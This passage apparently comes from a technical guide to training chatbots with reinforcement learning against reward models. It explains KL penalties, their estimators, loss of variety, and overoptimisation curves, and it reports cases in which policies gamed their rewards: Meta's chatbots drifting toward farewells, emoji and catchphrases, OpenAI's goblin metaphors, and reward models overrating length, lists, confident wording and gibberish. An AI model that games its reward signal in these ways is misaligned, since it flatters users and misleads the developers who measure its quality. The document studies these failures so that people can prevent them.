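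In the first update on a batch, every probability ratio should be exactly 1 because the policy has not changed yet. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, changes the ratios, so Huang and colleagues disable it. Low-precision arithmetic changes them too. Hugging Face found that rounding differences between its library's generation and training stages made PPO discard about 3% of its data. RLOO, which in this library applies the limit to the whole reply's ratio, discarded 20–40%. Hugging Face's post gives the example of a reply with a ratio of 12.2, but that calculation compares ten tokens with nine. Over the nine tokens in both lists, the ratio is close to 1. Rounding errors do accumulate over a long reply, but a miscount like this would also discard data and would be easier to fix.

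A rising reward doesn't rule out any of these errors, since the policy can learn to score well on a faulty program as readily as on a correct one. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of failed training runs on one or a few graphics cards, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Hugging Face's library prints sample replies at intervals during training, ten times per run by default. Reading them takes a few minutes and catches replies that never end, break off, or have the wrong format, since the average score can be good despite these faults.

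## How far the model can move before quality falls

Training can move a policy too far even when the code has no bugs. The classifier's scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from the replies that users rated, so developers measure how far it has moved and subtract a penalty from the score. The weight of that penalty has a large effect on what the trained policy writes.

### The KL penalty

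The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. For a given prompt, it is

KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / p_ref(y)), summed over all outputs y

where p is the policy's probability of an output and p_ref is the reference model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model writes a certain reply once in 100 times. A policy that always writes this reply has moved log 100 = 4.6 nats. If the reference model writes the reply once in a million times, the policy has moved 13.8 nats.

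The formula averages over the policy's own replies, so it heavily penalises replies that the reference model would rarely write, but only lightly penalises the loss of replies that it would. A policy that drops half of the reference model's replies and keeps the rest in proportion has moved only 0.69 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives the forward KL divergence, which penalises missing replies heavily. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual version worked better for training on mathematics, probably because the forward version kept outputs more random than the task required.

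Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL

β is the penalty weight, in points of reward per nat. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always writing a reply that the original model writes one time in 100 is 0.46 points, so the change is worthwhile only if that reply scores at least 0.46 points above the average.

This objective has an exact solution. Since R(y) = β × log(exp(R(y)/β)), the reward and the penalty fit into one logarithm:

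average reward − β × KL = −β × Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / (p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)))

Let Z be the sum of p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs, and let p\* be the distribution

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The right-hand side then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from p\*. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals p\*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

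Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the reference model ends 1% of its answers with a needless farewell, and the classifier scores these answers one point above the ordinary ones. The solution then gives:

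| β | Share of answers with the farewell | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

Setting β = 1 multiplies the odds of a farewell by e, or 2.7, while β = 0.1 multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A developer who tries β = 1 and β = 0.5 would see hardly any farewells and might not expect them in most answers at 0.1. On a 0-to-1 reward scale, the farewell adds only a quarter of a point, so at β = 0.1 it appears in 11% of answers.

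The solution describes where training would end if it ran long enough and the policy could represent any distribution. A run that stops early usually stays closer to the reference model. Some developers set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near its target.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

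There are too many possible replies to sum over, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from the replies the policy has just written. The simplest estimate, called k1, adds up log(p / p_ref) over a reply's tokens, where p is the policy's probability for a token and p_ref is the reference model's. If p is 0.30 and p_ref is 0.20, the token adds 0.41. If p falls to 0.10, the token adds −0.69. The average over many replies approaches the true value, but the estimate for a single reply is noisy and can be negative.

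A popular alternative, k3, computes for each token

k3 = r − 1 − log r, where r = p_ref / p

With k3, the same two tokens add 0.07 and 0.31. The extra term, r − 1, averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy, so k3 has the same average as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is usually less noisy.

A KL estimate with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient, depending on where the program uses it. The program can multiply the estimate by β and subtract the result from the reward. At β = 0.1, a reply that scores 4.2 and has a k1 of 3 nats then counts as 3.9. The program can instead add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly, but this leaves out the effect of the weights on which replies the policy writes. For k1, the remaining gradient averages zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient.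 Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise without providing a working penalty.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using RLOO and mathematics problems:

| Estimate and where it is used | Gradient correct on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k3 in the loss (common with GRPO) | No | Stable |
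| k1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |

Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward produced better models. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, it outperformed the other by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training topic. For the Llama model, the averages were 16% and 4%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also reports better results with k1 than with k3 when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows that when the penalty is in the loss, half the square of the whole reply's log ratio has the correct gradient on average.

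Shah and colleagues also found that lower values of β led to higher scores. Their reward came from checking answers against the correct ones, so the policy had few errors to exploit and the penalty mostly limited its improvement. That finding shouldn't guide the choice of β for a satisfaction classifier, which makes many more mistakes.

### Losing variety

If two replies have the same reward, the ideal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. Suppose the reference model offers to trace a late parcel three times as often as it offers to phone the courier. If both offers score 4.2, the ideal policy also offers to trace the parcel three times as often.

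A classifier almost never gives two replies the same score, though, and a weak penalty turns tiny differences in score into large differences in probability. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 points multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring reply by e⁵, or about 148. No satisfaction classifier described so far can measure such a gap reliably, so noise in its scores would determine which of the two offers the model keeps making. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same effect in image generators. With no penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring reply, a result that Korbak and Perez call distribution collapse.

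A model's answers can lose variety even when they all earn the same reward. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, using problems with several correct answers. An answer that is slightly more common at the start appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often and it becomes more common still. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which doesn't reward variety.

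*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves some of the reference model's variety but lowers accuracy on the training task. The penalty is worthwhile only if the reference model is already reasonably good.

Less variety may be acceptable or even welcome in a support chatbot, but a customer who rejects an answer and asks again will get the same one. Less variety also makes training worse, because most differences in score between nearly identical replies are noise, and GRPO magnifies that noise.

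### Selecting for the classifier's errors

Overoptimisation is training past the point where quality starts to fall while the reward meant to measure it keeps rising. It can happen even if the classifier scores almost every reply correctly.

Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of reply to a prompt. One reply in 1,000 is the overrated apology from the earlier example, with a predicted rating of 4.8 and an actual one of 2.0. One reply in ten is excellent, and the classifier and the users agree on 4.3. The rest are ordinary, and both give them 3.8. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

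| β | KL, in nats | Apologies | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Share of predicted gain that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.1% | 3.85 | 3.85 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 3.92 | 3.90 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3% | 4.05 | 3.96 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 7% | 4.13 | 3.95 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 58% | 4.58 | 2.95 | More than all of it |

With a strong penalty, most of the improvement is real, because excellent replies start out a hundred times more common than apologies and the policy mainly writes more of them. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, and the apologies become more common than the excellent replies. The predicted rating rises in every row, so the developer can't detect the problem from the reward.

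Random errors also inflate the predicted gain, but they do less damage. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. The expected share of a predicted gain that is real is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the quality of replies to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the classifier's errors do too, half of any predicted gain is real. Selecting more strongly for high predicted ratings increases the error but not its share of the predicted gain, so quality keeps rising. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern. They mainly suspect that this happens on text unlike the training data. For example, a classifier may have learned that longer answers are better,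 which was true of the answers it saw but stops being true at greater lengths.

How well the KL penalty protects quality depends heavily on how often the reward contains extreme errors, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves. If very large errors are rare enough and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the policy, provided quality has no upper limit. If they are more common, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and serving users no better. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally writes something with an enormous score.

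A reward with fixed limits rules out this extreme case. An expected rating can't exceed 5, whereas the log odds that Ziegler and colleagues used have no upper limit. Fixed limits don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, though. The reward in the apology example never exceeds 4.8, but the policy still ends up much worse than it started.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable under the reference model that using it in 1% of replies would move the policy by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The penalty works well against gibberish like this. But if the reference model writes an apology once in 1,000 replies, a policy can write only apologies and move just 6.9 nats. The reward model's errors on fluent, plausible text should therefore worry a developer most.

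### The curve measured in 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Paying people to judge every stage of many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the more trusted measure of quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on each small model's score, usually without a KL penalty.

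The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

gain in gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

This β is a constant fitted to the data and is unrelated to the penalty weight. The gain peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and equals β × d there. It falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β). Whatever the constants, that is e times the value of d at the peak, and e² ≈ 7.4 times the distance in nats. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at 55 nats.

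Larger reward models had almost the same α but a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell, and quality reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold reward substantially, while four passes over the same data did no better than one.

In the one experiment that varied the penalty weight, the KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It increased the small model's score, so the gap between predicted and gold reward widened. A run with a penalty stopped moving sooner, at a point that a run without one would have passed through. The team therefore compares the penalty to early stopping, and warns that the finding may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how fast the policy changes, which may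 have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

If the finding holds more generally, a developer can't make an unreliable classifier safe to optimise by choosing the right β. A penalty or an early stop can keep the policy near the peak, but the developer still needs a measure other than the classifier to find the peak.

The number of nats at the peak also depends on the method. Best-of-n selection samples n replies from the policy and uses the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. The usual formula for its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so a limit in nats that suits best-of-n selection may be far too strict for policy gradient training.

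These experiments measured only classifier error. The gold model both labelled the small models' training data and judged the results, so its labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels people give can also differ from what they really want, which is another source of overoptimisation.

### How much movement the data can support

More ratings should allow the policy to move further, but perhaps not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the possible improvement to the amount of data. In their mathematical model, a policy chooses among replies whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It may move at most K nats, and it can learn about quality only from M comparisons between pairs of replies. The largest possible average gain is then roughly

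σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where p is the share of all replies in the model that could answer a given prompt. If K is smaller than log(pM), the policy leaves some of the information in the data unused. If K is larger, the additional movement brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the budget. With p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5 and increases the largest possible gain by 12%. A company may therefore be unable to train its chatbot much harder, even with ten times more data.

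The team tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of gold reward. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57% for a straight line in M. The experiment strongly supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. The √(log M) curve also fitted well after the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

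The result is about choices between two replies, which carry different information from ratings of 1 to 5, and no formula converts one into the other. The labels also came from a model instead of people. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and directly calculated the reference-times-exponential solution on a fixed set of replies, without training any policies. Reinforcement learning uses more nats for the same improvement, so a developer can't directly use log M as the KL limit in training.

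### A production model that went too far

Overoptimised models have also reached users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays fictional characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's goal was engagement rather than satisfaction. The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies trained annotators would prefer.

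Before each release, the team calculated how often its reward models ranked the new version's reply above the previous version's. For successful versions, the figure was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal traffic. In a seven-day test with randomly assigned users, engagement depth, which measures how much the chatbot's users used it, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which reflects how many people used it, barely changed (+0.05%).

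Version 12 looked like the best yet when judged only by the first reward model. The team concluded that the policy had moved into regions where that model was unreliable. It then limited reward-model win rates to 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. Engagement rose again with versions 13 to 15.

The limits are plausible, but they are based on one clear failure among eight public releases, and Meta did not test them against other limits. Meta also changed its training data and its instructions to annotators after version 12, partly because the model was using too many emojis, so the later recovery can't be credited to the limits alone. A developer with a satisfaction classifier could calculate a similar win rate, but the right limit would depend on the classifier and on how different the two versions are.

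The same report shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time on new examples from the September batch. On the next three batches, from October to December, its accuracy was between 56% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The chatbot, the conversations and the annotators' questions all changed over these months, so changes to the chatbot explain only part of the drop.

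Meta's training included a KL penalty, but the reference model was a running average of the initial policy and later versions of it, so it moved along with the policy. Such a penalty slows each step without limiting the total distance. A company that resets the reference model for every new release has the same problem, because the KL divergence it measures in each round excludes the movement from earlier rounds.

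### Small policies and larger classifiers

It isn't clear whether small policies overoptimise sooner than large ones. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between predicted and gold reward was also almost the same.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights. At the same penalty weights, the smallest model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did, and its quality began to fall almost immediately.

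The smallest model also relied more on length. The researchers tested how well a summary's length alone predicted how much training had raised or lowered its probability. The relationship was much stronger for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two, and stronger at every size when the KL penalty kept the model closer to its reference. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, learns the simplest features that correlate with high preference. If so, a developer can't rely on a stronger KL penalty to stop a small model from learning that longer is better.

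These models learned directly from pairs of summaries, without a separate reward model. The policy acts as its own reward model in such methods, so a small policy also means a small reward model, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two caused the trouble. Fine-tuning with a satisfaction classifier separates the two, because a small policy can learn from a larger classifier.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of the policy and the judge separately. They trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that picked the better of two stories. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the 4-billion-parameter policy it was training.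 The benefit was less regular for judges that reasoned in writing before choosing.

Quality can fall steeply after it peaks. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, which ranks models by their wins against each other. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501. At that step, a policy trained with the same kind of judge, but one that had not learned from any preference data, was rated 542. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate than reasoning judges on held-out stories, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

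Larger reward models also did better in other studies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports consistently higher gold scores with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, which is close to the size a small team might use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

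A larger classifier adds fairly little memory because it is frozen during training. Replacing a 150-million-parameter classifier with a 1.5-billion-parameter one adds 2.7 GB to the 27.3 GB that RLOO needs for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, by the rule of thumb of 2 bytes per frozen parameter. The larger classifier also takes longer to score each reply. If more ratings are available, a small team should probably use those first, since extra data helped more than a larger classifier in Chai's tests.

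## Surface features that raise the score

A satisfaction classifier learns which features of a text accompany high ratings. Some of these features cause the high ratings, while others only tend to appear alongside the causes. The difference hardly matters for predicting ratings of the old chatbot's replies, but it matters in reinforcement learning because the policy can learn to produce the accompanying features without the ones that cause high ratings.

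Suppose a shop's old chatbot finds half of the late parcels that customers ask about. Customers rate it 4.5 on average when it finds the parcel and 2.5 when it doesn't. The chatbot ends with a warm farewell in 40% of the successful cases and 10% of the unsuccessful ones. Four in five farewells therefore follow a success, so replies with a farewell average 4.1 and replies without one average 3.3. A classifier that can't detect from the text whether the chatbot found the parcel will add 0.8 points for a farewell, and its predictions for the old chatbot will be correct on average.

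Before training, a quarter of the replies contain a farewell. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a farewell by e⁴, or about 55, which raises their share to 95%. The average predicted rating rises from 3.5 to 4.06. But the chatbot still finds only half of the parcels, so a farewell no longer indicates success. If farewells have no effect of their own, customers will still give the chatbot an average rating of 3.5.

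*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains why training finds such features so readily. Reducing a complex judgement to a single number preserves simple features such as length, and these are easier to produce than better answers.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues give the most detailed public account of this in a live service. They trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter chatbot on heart reactions instead of five-point ratings, using the best of four replies instead of a policy gradient.

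Users could add a heart to any message, and did so for about 0.1% of them. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. They trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier on a million messages, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the classifier had enough examples of them to learn from.

To test the classifier, the team scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. This strong correlation shows that the classifier can rank chatbots that weren't trained to raise its score. Scoring a chatbot is harder once training has pushed it towards responses that the classifier scores wrongly.

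The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight of the heart classifier. The other two reward models, which scored helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
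| Live heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message, because users often gave a heart as they left. Both versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often and ended only about half as many replies with a follow-up question. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the version with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly says goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

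The farewells were the most obvious fault, but they can explain only a little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of responses that contain one from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

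The researchers report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on pairs has no natural zero. On the usual pairwise scale, a difference of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than readers might assume from "16%".

The classifier seems to have been roughly right about how users would react. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, within the margins of error of the live results (1% to 19% and 19% to 37%). Users gave more hearts to a chatbot that was less helpful and more inclined to end the conversation, so at least part of the problem was rating error. Saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello looks more like classifier error, since few users would give that a heart, but such cases are too rare to affect the averages.

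Hearts also give no information about most users. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000, which doesn't show what people thought of the other 998,720. Ratings from 1 to 5 are better in this respect because an unhappy user can at least leave a 1.

The team had made sure the classifier's score depended little on reply length (the correlation was 0.10), and the length of replies changed by no more than 2% during training. But the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

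### Four biases in models of user reactions

Nie and colleagues had similar trouble with Meta's character chatbots. They trained classifiers to predict several kinds of user reaction, including a thumbs up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They decided not to use any of these classifiers as the reward for reinforcement learning, and kept two only to help rank candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning. They give four reasons and report no measurements for them, but all four problems could also affect a satisfaction classifier.

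Users often ignore a clarifying question and react to the concrete answer that comes later. The thumbs-up classifier therefore scored wordy answers higher than clarifying questions. With ratings from 1 to 5, customers might give "What is your order number?" a 3, or skip it, and then give a 5 to the answer. The policy would then learn to answer without asking, even if it had to guess which parcel the customer meant. Giving every reply the whole conversation's rating reduces this bias, because the question gets the same 5 as the answer it helped produce.

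Thumbs up were also common at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. A classifier trained on them learns to reward pleasantries, which can lead to sycophancy. Satisfaction surveys may make this worse, because many services ask for a rating only at the end. If the developer attaches that rating to the last reply, the classifier learns mostly from closing remarks and has little basis for scoring replies from the middle of a conversation. Copying the rating to every reply adds examples from the middle, but farewells will still correlate with high ratings if bad conversations seldom end with a friendly goodbye.

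The share of positive reactions varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier could therefore predict reactions by recognising the task, just as the shop's classifier could predict ratings by distinguishing questions about opening hours from questions about lost parcels. Comparing replies to the same prompt removes most of this difference, but a reply can still score higher if it resembles a reply to an easier task. For example, if a reply about a lost parcel also mentions opening hours, the classifier might mistake the conversation for an easy one and raise the score.

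Finally, the classifiers relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. A customer who has just written "Brilliant, thank you!" will probably give a 5 whatever the chatbot says next, and a furious customer may give a 1 to a reply that solves the problem. Comparing replies to the same prompt cancels out the effect of mood, but the classifiers may have learned little more than noise about the replies themselves. If training covers whole conversations, the policy can also raise its reward by cheering customers up early, whether or not it helps them later.

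### Length, formatting and confident wording

Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons overrate surface features too, and length is the best-known example. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research reporting that training can turn a slight preference for longer answers in the data into a much stronger one.

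Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested several surface features. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature and keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people compared the two versions of 100 answers. The researchers compared these judgements with the scores of four reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and the verdicts of three commercial language models.

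These reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. People often liked the lists too, so the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vague wording, the models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The reward models were all trained on the same preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. A small imbalance in the training data may therefore be enough to produce a strong preference in the reward model. However, the rewriting was imperfect, and 100 answers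 per feature is a small sample.

Correcting for length can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model based on DeBERTa, a compact text encoder, did no better than chance at choosing between the wrong answer and the short correct one, but it usually preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one, evidently because of its length. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove this bias, penalised long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

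All five models also penalised uncertainty. Beginning a correct answer with words like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models ranked the confident one higher. A satisfaction classifier with the same bias would teach the parcel chatbot to say that a parcel will arrive on Thursday when it should say that Thursday is likely.

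A good average score can hide a reward model's heavy reliance on style. The uncorrected reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) scored 87.6% on the easy part of a benchmark, where the better answer is also more elaborate in style. It scored 42.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing, on the hard part, where the worse answer is more elaborate.

Small models may be more likely to learn such shortcuts. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The reward came from simple rules that checked the form of the output and favoured refusals. A much larger judge model found reward hacking in 42.6% of outputs from a 2-billion-parameter model and 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter one. A satisfaction classifier is harder to exploit than these rules, so the rates themselves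 won't apply to it.

The same researchers advise against RLOO when a reward is exploitable, based on a stress test in which the reward was 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Hacking rates were 67–68% with RLOO and 48–53% with GRPO. But RLOO may have learned the phrase faster because its updates were larger. If one reply in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.47 under GRPO. The test's two rewards were 6 points apart, while expected ratings on a 1-to-5 scale can differ by at most 4 points and usually differ by far less for replies to the same prompt.

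### Emoji, catchphrases and goblins

A classifier that scores one reply at a time can't detect that the chatbot has used the same phrase in its last ten conversations. Each use may earn a good rating from someone new to the phrase, which becomes annoying only with repetition. Nie and colleagues found that their character model overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each with a frequency of 3% to 5%. The model also sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

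The model's use of emoji rose sharply in version 11 and in version 12, the version that lost engagement. To find out whether the reward model was responsible, the team removed all emoji from replies before scoring them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and began to clean up the training prompts too.

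That is plausible, but the reward model could still have contributed. Its input included the words around the missing emoji, and if it gave high scores to excited wording, training would favour excited replies, which tend to contain emoji. Either way, removing a feature from the classifier's input doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop producing more of it.

Some of these habits are too odd for a developer to predict. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to often use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later noticed that two thirds of them were in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, although those replies made up only 2.5% of the total.

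OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when the personality was off. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but the next model, GPT-5.5, had already begun training and mentioned the creatures even more often. The reward measured style instead of user satisfaction, but a phrase that a satisfaction classifier scores highly could spread in the same way from one kind of conversation to all the others.

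### High scores for nonsense

In the extreme case, a reward model gives high scores to text that no reader would accept. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for such text. Nearly all the gibberish they found scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, even though the reward model ranked first on a leading benchmark. Random text scored very low, so the model did not overrate all unfamiliar text, and it took optimisation to find the text it did overrate.

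The researchers designed their search to produce text outside natural language and left out the KL penalty that would normally keep a policy away from such text. Readable text of an unfamiliar kind is a more realistic danger, such as the overlong replies that Li and colleagues got when they trained with a pairwise reward model.

### Looking for these features before training

A developer can find many of these features before training starts by comparing how often they appear in high-rated and low-rated replies. *Patterning in Practice* did this for 74,508 pairs of responses, subtracting each feature's value in the rejected response from its value in the chosen one. The features included character count and the number of words in capitals.

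Ratings from 1 to 5 don't come in pairs, so the developer should compare replies on the same topic. Otherwise, if replies about lost parcels are long and get low ratings, length will appear to lower ratings even if customers with lost parcels prefer a detailed reply.

A difference in frequency doesn't show whether users like the feature. To find out, the developer can have someone add the feature to a sample of replies, then measure how much the classifier's prediction changes and how much new users' ratings change. Suppose the shop gets these results:

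| Feature | Share of replies rated 5 | Share of replies rated 1 or 2 | Change in predicted rating when added | Change in users' ratings when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm farewell | 34% | 12% | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Numbered steps | 30% | 15% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Clarifying question | 10% | 25% | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Numbered steps are harmless, because the classifier's scores for them match users' ratings. Training will make farewells more common without making users more satisfied. It will also make clarifying questions rarer, although users slightly prefer replies that have them. A developer who looks only for features that raise the score will miss this kind of loss, which happened to follow-up questions at Meta.

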